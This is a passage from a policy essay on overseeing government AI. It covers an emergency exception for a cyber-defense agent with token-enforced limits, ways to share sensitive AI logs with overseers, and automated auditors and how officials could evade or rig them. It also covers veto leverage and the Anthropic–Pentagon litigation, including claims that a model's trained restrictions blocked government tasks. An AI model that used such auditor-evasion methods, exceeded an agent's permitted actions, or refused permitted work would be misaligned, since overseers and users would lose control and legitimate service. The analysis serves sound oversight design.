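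A model's finding is easier to review than a person's in one respect. If the agency keeps the input data and the exact version of the model, a reviewer can run the finding again, change one detail and see whether the result changes. Nobody could do that with the army's judgment in *Korematsu*. But the reviewer would need all the data, including any evidence against the finding.

### An exception for a cyber-defense agent

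Suppose an agency with 20,000 computers uses an AI agent to defend its network. The agency sees 10,000 suspicious events a year, as in the example above. Ordinary approval from two people takes about 30 minutes, and some attacks spread faster than that. An exception for the agent could look like this, though the numbers are invented and the agency would have to test them.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
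| Who may use it | The agent, or any of three named duty officers |
| Required finding | Two detectors from different developers agree that serious damage will occur within 30 minutes |
| What it permits | Blocking up to 200 outside addresses and disconnecting up to 100 of the agency's computers |
| Who hears about it | A duty officer within 10 seconds, and the agency's inspector general within 5 minutes |
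| When it ends | After 60 minutes, unless a duty officer extends it once, for up to 4 hours |
| Who reviews it | The inspector general, who gets the evidence within 24 hours and decides within 7 days |
| If the review goes against the agency | It reverses any remaining effects within 1 hour, deletes the data it collected within 24 hours and tells the people affected within 30 days |
| Repeated misuse | Two adverse reviews in 90 days suspend the agent's authority until it passes new tests |
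| Yearly limit | 20 uses by the agent, after which only a duty officer may use the exception |

The agent may not act on anyone else's network, delete files or read messages. All its permitted steps are easy to reverse, so a wrong decision usually causes an hour's disruption. A counterattack would still need ordinary approval. Separate software would check a signed token before each step, as in the newer hospital designs, so the agent couldn't exceed its limits.

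The 60-minute limit gives the two approvers twice the time they normally need. If they approve the action, it continues under the ordinary rule. If they don't answer, the blocks expire unless a duty officer extends them. Letting them expire carries some risk during a real attack, but a duty officer will have known about it almost from the start.

With two independent detectors, the agency should expect about 11 emergencies a year. The inspector general would need about 65 hours to review them, at six hours each. A single detector would produce 110 emergencies, which would take about 660 hours to review, and the inspector general would soon be in the position of the Norwegian hospitals. With two detectors, if emergencies occurred independently, the total would exceed 20 in only about one year in 250. A total above 20 would therefore suggest that attacks had increased, that a detector was failing,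 or that someone was using the exception to avoid asking for permission.

An attacker could also exploit the yearly limit by provoking 20 false alarms and then striking. For this reason, the defense stays available after the limit is reached, but a duty officer must decide whether to use it. The officer might need a minute or two, which is too slow for the fastest attacks, so the agency should be able to ask for a higher limit when it can show that someone is deliberately setting off the alarms.

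An official could misuse even these modest powers. A hundred computers might include every machine in the inspector general's office, and disconnecting them would look like routine defense. The rule should exempt that office's computers and any the agency uses to report to Congress or the courts. The people who run those computers should decide whether to disconnect them.

The choice of reviewer is the weakest part of the design. The president can fire an inspector general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A judge would be more independent, but courts don't normally decide whether the government should disconnect its own computers. Congress could have the Government Accountability Office receive the same evidence and publish its own assessment. Under *Bowsher*, the office couldn't suspend the agent, but its assessment would make a compliant inspector general easier to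 notice.

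## Telling overseers without leaking secrets

Inspectors general, judges and legislators can review what a government AI system did only if they can see a record of it, and that record can be extremely sensitive. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to plan the capture of a militia leader. A human planner might leave a two-page memo, but the system's log would contain the address, the report that led to it (with details that could identify the informant), a note that the agency's drones can't see the back of the house, and the reasons for rejecting three other plans. An enemy who read it would learn what the agency can't see and how it will probably plan its next raid.

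Such a log can leak if an overseer talks about it, if hackers break into the overseer's network, or if someone gets into the agency's central log store. Choosing discreet overseers doesn't stop hackers, and securing the overseers' network doesn't protect the agency's store. Forethought's proposal for comprehensive logs would create a tempting target even if no overseer ever opened them.

Suppose an agency keeps logs of 50 operations, and any one store has a 1% chance of a breach each year. With a single store, it has a 1% chance of losing all 50 logs. With a separate store for each log, it has a 39.5% chance of losing at least one but almost no chance of losing them all. Either way, it loses half a log a year on average. The single store is worse mainly because a spy would try much harder to get into it, and because 50 logs together show patterns that a single log doesn't.

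### The chance that somebody talks

If each of n people has the same chance p of leaking a secret within a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.5%, that is 3.9% for 8 people and 18.2% for 40. The chance is also 18.2% for 8 people over five years, so shortening the time a secret must last helps as much as telling fewer people.

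Overseers are rarely the only people who know a secret. AI reduces the number of officials involved, which makes secrets safer overall but makes overseers a larger part of the remaining risk. Telling eight legislators about an operation adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a leak if 200 officials already know, and 3.6 points if only 20 do.

Nobody knows the value of p. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. For each case he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure over that time was at least 50%, and solved for p. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years,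 gave about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave about 245 in a million. Even at the FBI rate, a group of eight people would have only a 0.2% chance of a leak in a year.

The headcounts are mostly guesses. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that 30,000 was the agency's entire workforce. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a p about a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to get a low estimate. But he also used only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimate up, and he admits this possible bias. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can correct for it, because nobody can count the secrets that people kept. Hagen also thinks the three cases are too different to average, since researchers published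 the Tuskegee results in scientific journals. Robbins also found a calculus error, which Grimes fixed in *Correction* (2016), but the error matters only when the number of people changes over time.

The estimates also fit oversight poorly because all three cases involved alleged wrongdoing, and the people who exposed them objected to it. A legislator who hears about a lawful operation has less moral reason to reveal it, though perhaps a political one. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ways of sharing a log than for predicting leaks.

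### The Gang of Eight

US law already limits who hears about some of the most sensitive operations. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* covers actions meant to influence conditions abroad without the US role becoming apparent. The president must approve each one in a written finding and normally has to report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are both parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

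The president must give the eight members written reasons for keeping the group small. The other committee members must at least be told that a finding exists and be given a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or give the eight members new reasons for restricting it, and the law doesn't limit how often a president can renew the restriction. The president must also give written notice of significant changes to an operation, such as those that bring a serious risk of death.

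A president who tells nobody in Congress about a covert action in advance must inform the full intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a president who doesn't tell the Gang of Eight in advance would apparently lose the option of telling only them afterwards.

Congress created the rule in 1980, after Jimmy Carter waited until the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran was over before telling the intelligence committees about it. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group so that at least somebody in the oversight system would know. Congress said it was not claiming the power to approve covert actions. The eight members of Congress told under the rule can object privately, and they can try to persuade the committees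 not to refill the CIA reserve fund that usually pays for an operation's first stage. But critics say these members can't take notes, ask their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the best-known version of this complaint. On July 17, 2003, after a briefing on George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. Media Matters (2006) quotes the letter, where he wrote that he was neither a technician nor an attorney. Without staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He released the letter in December 2005, after the press revealed the program. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney replied.

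The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said that a senator has significant tools and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). He thought Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with other members who knew, and he remembered Rockefeller supporting the program. Rockefeller answered that the administration hadn't fully informed Congress. Roberts was right that the briefed members could talk to each other, but the stronger tools, such as cutting off money, need the votes of colleagues who didn't know what they would be voting on.

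Rockefeller's complaint would be more serious for government AI, because a senator without a technician can't do much with a log of a model's decisions. If the eight could consult four cleared experts, and each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 3.9% to 5.8%. That increase seems acceptable if it means overseers understand what they are reading.

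The covert-action rule also leaves out a lot of government AI. The definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, along with traditional military and law enforcement activities. The rule might therefore not cover a surveillance model or a targeting system, though other reporting laws might apply.

### What Congress heard about Venezuela and Iran

In early November 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers that the United States lacked legal authority to invade Venezuela and remove Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the Senate rejected a measure to block an attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026). On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Maduro in Caracas. OPB's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026)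 reports that the White House briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation had begun. Republican Senator Susan Collins said Congress should have heard earlier, according to The Daily Signal.

The Washington Times (2026) reported Rubio's three reasons for not telling Congress before the raid. He said the raid depended on conditions that officials checked night after night, so they had no fixed date to announce. He also said that it was a law enforcement matter and that the White House feared leaks. Donald Trump was blunter on this last point, saying "Congress has a tendency to leak."

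The lack of a date is a weak reason, because officials could have told eight people that a raid might come within two weeks. Barack Obama's administration briefed the eight on the events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to Scripps News. The law enforcement argument is stronger than it may sound, because the covert-action rule has exclusions. Trump also announced the raid within hours, so he wasn't trying to hide the US role for long. War powers law has its own requirements, but telling the eight about an openly acknowledged operation seems to be largely a custom. PolitiFact says administrations usually follow it.

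Eight weeks later, the administration did notify the Gang of Eight before striking Iran. Rubio briefed them for an hour on Tuesday, February 24, and called them before the strikes began that Saturday, reaching seven. According to Michigan Public, the Armed Services Committees heard only after the strikes had started. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Rubio didn't reach Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, but Semafor's sources said Himes did get advance word.

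So a general distrust of Congress can't fully explain the silence over Venezuela. A leak might have endangered a small raiding party more than it would an air campaign that officials had already hinted at in public. But the Iran notice shows that members can do little with limited notification. Himes publicly called the campaign "a war of choice with no strategic endgame" only after the bombing had begun.

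### Who leaks

Trump's charge against Congress is hard to test because investigators seldom prove who leaked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI told Congress in 2010 that indictments in media leak cases are very difficult to obtain. Pozen, in *The Leaky Leviathan*, writes that classified information flows constantly to the press and that the government almost never enforces its laws against leaking. In 1986 the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who was also defending his own institution, held executive officials largely responsible for leaks (Engelberg, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*, 1986).

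Not telling Congress about the Venezuela raid beforehand didn't keep it secret. The New York Times and The Washington Post learned of it shortly before it began and held the story to avoid endangering troops, according to Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026). Their source isn't public, but it is unlikely to have been a legislator, since the administration hadn't told Congress.

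An Army soldier who helped plan the raid also allegedly bet on it. In an April 2026 press release, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, the Justice Department accuses him of placing about 13 bets worth $33,034 on a prediction market and making about $410,000. The charges are unproven. Bets like these could warn an enemy who watches the odds, even if the bettor never tells anyone anything.

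Some leaks are accidents. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group chat for senior executive officials on the messaging app Signal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted the timing of upcoming air strikes in Yemen there. No congressional overseer was involved in the mistake.

Congress has had leak cases too. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the committee's former security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. The executive branch probably leaks more in total, but far more people there have access to secrets, so its officials aren't necessarily less discreet than senators. Still, when hundreds of officials already know a secret, keeping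 it from eight legislators probably reduces the risk of a leak only slightly.

### When hackers reach the overseers

Hackers can steal logs even from a discreet overseer. In August 2025 the federal courts acknowledged attacks on their electronic filing system, and Politico reported that the intruders might have learned the identities of confidential informants. In November the Congressional Budget Office confirmed a breach of its network. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese hackers had entered email systems used by the staff of several House committees, including Intelligence and Armed Services.

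The government keeps classified records on separate networks, and these reports don't establish that the hackers reached those networks. Executive agencies get hacked too. In 2015, the federal personnel agency disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Still, sending every overseer a copy of a log gives hackers more places to steal it from.

After an earlier breach came to light, the courts began in 2021 to accept their most sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device, and store them on computers with no outside connection. Paper works for a warrant application, but nobody can search a million-entry AI log on paper. Overseers could instead read logs at the agency, on a machine that never leaves the building. This avoids making copies, but the agency might see what the overseers search for and work out whom they suspect.

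### Ways to show overseers less

One approach is to give different overseers different amounts of detail. Every member of a committee might see how many operations a system planned and under what legal authority. The eight and a few cleared experts would also see the targets, and only an investigator with a written reason could open a full log. Even a count can reveal a secret, though. If the total for a system that plans hostage rescues goes from zero to one, anyone following a kidnapping can guess whose rescue is being planned. The members who see only totals also have to trust that someone with more access has looked at the details.

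Overseers could also get the full log after a delay. This would protect the timing of a raid, which stops being secret once the raid is over. It wouldn't protect an informant who may be in danger for decades, or hide a gap in drone coverage that the agency still hasn't fixed. Overseers would also learn of actions too late to prevent them, and officials would have time to alter the log.

Cryptography can reveal such alterations. A cryptographic commitment proves that a record existed at a certain time without showing what is in it:

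1. The agency's software combines a log entry with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code.
2. The software sends the code to the overseers immediately. They can't work out the entry from it.
3. When the overseers are allowed to see the entry, the agency gives them the entry and the random number.
4. The overseers run the same function. If anyone has changed even a comma, the codes won't match.

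Without the random number, an enemy who stole the codes could test likely addresses and dates until one matched.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system like this for secret court orders that let investigators obtain people's electronic data. Judges, law enforcement agencies and technology companies each publish commitments to their part of the process. They then show that their records are consistent by using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Courts can also calculate joint totals without showing each other their own figures. In tests, these methods were efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary.

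The codes still reveal how many entries there are and when they appeared, so a burst at midnight could give away a raid. The software could hide this by sending the same number of codes every hour, using dummies to fill the gaps. A commitment also can't prove that an entry is true or that officials logged everything. If several parties make commitments, an entry missing from one party's records may show up in another's. For government AI, the company running the data center could separately commit to a record of how much the system was used, but that wouldn't catch officials who ran a copy on their own hardware.

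An automated auditor could read every log inside the agency's network and report only suspicious entries to overseers. Forethought proposes this kind of flagging. O'Keefe and colleagues list it as an open research question whether AI could audit government AI without revealing sensitive information. Suppose a system produces 100,000 entries a year, ten of them abusive, and the auditor catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Overseers would see about 109 entries instead of 100,000. But about 100 of the 109 would concern legitimate operations, and one abusive entry would go unreported.

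The auditor has to read everything, so a hacker who took control of it could see as much as one who broke into the agency's main store. The auditor's rules are sensitive too, because an official who knows what triggers a flag can word requests to avoid being flagged. Whoever maintains the auditor could also make it ignore certain entries.

Commitments offer a partial check on such tampering. Overseers who hold the codes for all 100,000 entries can pick 100 at random and require the agency to open them, though this means seeing some legitimate secrets. If someone had made the auditor ignore 1,000 entries, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it ignored only the ten abusive ones, the chance would be about 1%.

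## Vetoes used for leverage

An overseer who can stop an action can demand something in return for allowing it. A committee chair who has no objection to an agency's flood-forecasting model could still hold it up until the agency reopens an office in her district. A year later, she might use the same power to stop illegal surveillance. Anyone who designs a check therefore has to consider what its holder could use it to demand.

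### How vetoes add up

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he places policies on a line and assumes that each player prefers whatever is closest to their own position. If players at positions 2 and 8 must both agree, they can't move a policy that lies between them, because any move takes it further from one of them.

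Adding players doesn't always extend the deadlock, because the number of vetoes matters less than how far apart their holders are. A third player at 5 changes nothing, since any move that suits the other two also suits this one. A third player at 10 extends the deadlock to everything from 2 to 10.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. Suppose the line measures how much surveillance an AI system carries out, with none at 0. If the agency may act first, it can pick any level from 2 to 8, and the two players will never agree to change it. If it needs their approval first, it can get at most 4, because the player at 2 prefers no surveillance to any level above 4. Tsebelis makes a similar point about courts and bureaucrats, who gain freedom when legislators are too divided to overrule them.

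Francis Fukuyama, also a political scientist, uses "vetocracy" for a system in which so many people and groups can block decisions that the government can't act for the common good. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that the United States has become one, because polarized parties and organized interests now block decisions with checks that were supposed to produce compromise. He wants governments to be accountable but thinks they also need the capacity to act.

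In 1998, the law professor Michael Heller described a related problem with property, the tragedy of the anticommons. People underuse a resource when too many owners can keep others out, the opposite of the overuse that happens when nobody can. Heller noticed that shops in Moscow stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease and occupy the same shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree.

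Suppose an agency's projects are worth anything from 0 to 100 to it, with every value equally likely, and each veto holder asks for something in return for its consent without knowing the project's value or consulting the others. A single holder does best by asking for something worth 50, and half of the projects go ahead. Two holders each ask for 33, so only a third go ahead. Four each ask for 20, or 80 in total, and only a fifth go ahead. The four together get an average of 16 per project, compared with 25 for the single holder, so having more vetoes leaves even the veto holders worse off as a group.

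Government officials who use a veto as leverage usually want something other than money, which may be a policy change, an appointment or a favor for a district. How much they can demand depends on the losses from blocking (B) or delaying (D) a legitimate action, while the reason for giving them a veto is to prevent the harm from an abusive action (H). A legislator with a veto over both a missile-warning model and a model that sets parking fines would gain more by holding up the first, even if the second treated people much less fairly.

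### More than 400 promotions

In early 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, began blocking the promotions of generals and admirals. The Senate normally approves these in large batches by unanimous consent, so one objection, known as a hold, stops the whole batch. Tuberville wanted the Pentagon to drop a policy it had adopted after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The policy gave leave and travel money to service members who had to go to another state for an abortion.

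Tuberville argued that the Pentagon was spending public money in a way Congress had not approved, and that acting officers could fill any vacant post. The officers he was blocking had not made the abortion policy and could not change it. Military leaders said the hold damaged readiness and made families postpone moves. In August, the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all lacked a confirmed chief at the same time.

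By December the hold covered more than 400 officers. Several Republican senators had criticized it publicly, and a Senate committee had approved a temporary rule that would have let the Senate vote on officers in groups. On December 5 Tuberville released nearly all of them, and the Senate confirmed about 425 that day. He released the last few, who were up for four-star posts, later that month. The hold had lasted almost ten months without changing the Pentagon's policy, which stayed in place until January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

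The majority can still vote on each officer separately, so a hold isn't a formal veto. The hold worked because the Senate couldn't spare the time for separate votes, which the Congressional Research Service estimated would have taken about three months of eight-hour days for the first 250 or so officers.

O'Keefe's plan to have Congress approve each AI system by law could create the same opening for leverage. If the president sent 40 systems a year and each took 20 hours of debate and voting, the total would be 800 hours, a very large share of the Senate's time in session. Senate leaders would soon want to approve routine systems by unanimous consent, and any senator could then delay them over an unrelated dispute. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing each system a vote after a short, fixed debate.

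### What partisan investigations achieve

An investigation can't stop an executive action by itself, so it gives investigators much less to bargain with than a veto would. In *Investigating the President* (2016), the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler count nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings in Congress between 1898 and 2014. Presidents faced more of these hearings in the House when the other party controlled it, especially in polarized periods. The pattern was weaker in the Senate.

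Kriner and Schickler estimate that 20 additional days of hearings in a month reduced the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. They control for other influences such as the economy, but a real scandal can both cause hearings and lower approval, so the estimate may include some of the scandal's own effect. They also trace how investigations led to new laws and how presidents sometimes changed course on their own to avoid further damage.

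For government AI, these findings suggest that party rivalry gives somebody a reason to examine what the president's systems are doing, which is what Madison hoped ambition would achieve. But the scrutiny is likely to weaken when one party controls both the White House and Congress, which is when an abusive president would have the most freedom. Congress could give the minority party a right to obtain AI logs without the majority's approval. This would let the minority examine the systems without giving it as much bargaining power as a veto would.

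### Telling obstruction from protection

Defenders of checks reply that people call a veto obstruction when it blocks something they want and protection when it blocks something they fear. Tuberville's supporters thought he was defending Congress's control of spending. Judging the holder's motives doesn't help much, because someone who wants to embarrass the president may still stop an illegal program. Four questions about the refusal itself work better:

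1. Could the agency meet the objection by changing the action? If a legislator objects that a surveillance system keeps data for too long, the agency can shorten the period. No general could have met Tuberville's objection.
2. Would the holder refuse the same request from a president of their own party? A reviewer who refuses 12 of 40 requests from one administration and 3 of 40 from the next may be biased, or the first administration may have made worse requests. An auditor could hide who made the requests and ask other reviewers to judge a sample of them again.
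3. Which requests does the holder block? Someone protecting the public should mostly refuse the dangerous ones, while someone seeking leverage will prefer the ones the agency needs most urgently.
4. Has the holder given reasons under their own name, and can anybody overrule them?

The answers to these questions may conflict. Tuberville did badly on the first but fairly well on the fourth, since he acted openly and the Senate could have overruled him, though only slowly. Congress also routinely attaches unrelated demands to spending bills, which the Constitution allows. Doing badly on the first question therefore doesn't make a refusal illegitimate, but it is a good reason to keep bargaining over unrelated demands out of urgent AI decisions.

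A statute can include some of these tests. It could list the permitted grounds for refusing an AI system, require a written reason that cites one of them, and let a majority of a larger body overrule the refusal. Veto holders could still obstruct by staying silent or leaving seats empty, and those tactics need a different remedy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, accused Anthropic, one of its suppliers, of seeking a veto. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans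 and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Hegseth issued his order requiring "any lawful use" terms in Pentagon AI contracts on January 9, 2026.

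There was a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Congress decides by law what the military may do, and an elected president commands it. A supplier that forbids lawful uses adds limits that no voter approved. In a March 2 memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

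Michael illustrated the second complaint with a hypothetical missile attack that leaves the military about 90 seconds to respond. According to the Pentagon's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a scenario like this by saying officials could call the company. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

Michael said in a later court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, the call was a way to get permission for something the contract otherwise prohibited. But offering exceptions can make a supplier look more like a veto holder, because commanders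 know in advance what a fixed ban rules out, while an exception by telephone requires a company executive's decision during an operation.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the two sides also disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a contractor. Lin noted that the record didn't show what concerned the executive, and that before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it the company had no objection.

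On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

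The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. On March 3 he made the formal designation under two laws, so two courts heard the case.

### Two rulings on one supplier

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

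Lin relied heavily on undisputed evidence about how the Pentagon runs Claude. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the main reason for the label. Government lawyers had called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a July hearing, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That opacity supports the government's worry about hidden behavior, but every supplier's models are opaque.

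On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

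On the facts, the majority argued that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which has more safeguards than the government one. Anthropic has no remote switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

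Both courts used the timeline to decide whether the Pentagon was retaliating for speech, and they reached opposite conclusions. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority saw the refusal as the cause. Lin saw the publicity as the cause, because the contract limits had also been in place for two years without anybody calling them a security risk, and the threat of a label came only after the dispute reached the press. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

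Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling because she disagreed with the majority about what the statute means, and she didn't reach the speech question. She thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. As CCIA quotes her, the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The next supplier would then have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

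The rulings on the statutes can both stand, because one law requires an adversary and the other doesn't. But the courts disagree about the First Amendment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company's main warning is that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

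Rozenshtein and former military leaders filed briefs in support of Anthropic, and Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed one in support of the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His strongest point is that a military that has built its planning around one model can't replace it quickly.

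The case also fits the pattern of using a power for something other than its purpose, though the two courts would disagree about who did this. In Lin's view, Hegseth used a power meant for keeping out saboteurs to punish a critic. The majority's view is that he used it for its proper purpose, because a supplier that can restrict a model is itself the risk.

### How a supplier differs from a public check

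Anthropic's limits do fairly well on the four questions above. The company objected to the prohibited uses themselves, and its limits predated Trump's second term and covered two of the most dangerous things a government could do with AI. Anthropic also explained the limits publicly. But a refusal can pass these tests even when whoever makes it has no public authority to do so.

| | Act of Congress | Court order | Supplier's refusal |
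|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Voters elect the members | The Constitution and statutes give judges the power | Owners and managers choose the company's terms |
| Transparency | Public text and recorded votes | Usually written reasons, though some courts are secret | Contracts may be confidential, and training is hard to inspect |
| Appeal | Repeal, or a challenge in court | A higher court | Nobody can reverse it on the merits, but the government can buy elsewhere |

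A supplier has a veto only if the government can't turn to another supplier. If five companies could do a job and each had an independent 40% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 1% of the time. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which suggests that Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't stop the operation. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the opposite, because it would have treated Claude as essential. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and a supplier has more leverage during such a changeover than after it.

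A supplier's limits are also a weak safeguard for the public. Anthropic can't monitor or enforce its contract limits, so they depend largely on the Pentagon keeping its word. Another supplier may accept the uses Anthropic refused. A company could drop its limits to win a contract, or add new ones that suit its business. Restrictions trained into a model are harder for officials to get around than contract limits, but outsiders can't examine them as easily.

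Congress could settle much of this dispute by deciding whether agencies may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing. An "any lawful use" clause would then include any limits Congress set. Until Congress decides, a company's refusal to sell may be one of the few obstacles to these uses outside the executive. The government can respond to a refusal by buying elsewhere, which leaves both sides free. If it also excludes the company from other firms' defense work, it pressures every supplier to agree in advance. Forethought's advice to buy from several developers protects the public less if none of them can safely refuse.

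### Who inherits a check

Every later defense secretary, including those Hegseth's supporters distrust, will be able to use the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law. A future secretary could demand that a supplier help track lawful gun owners on military bases and threaten it with the same label if it refused.

The independent counsel, the protected prosecutor whom the Court upheld in *Morrison*, shows how opinions of a check change with its target. Republicans came to resent the office during the long investigation of the Iran-Contra affair under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Many Democrats turned against it after Kenneth Starr's investigation of Bill Clinton. Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999.

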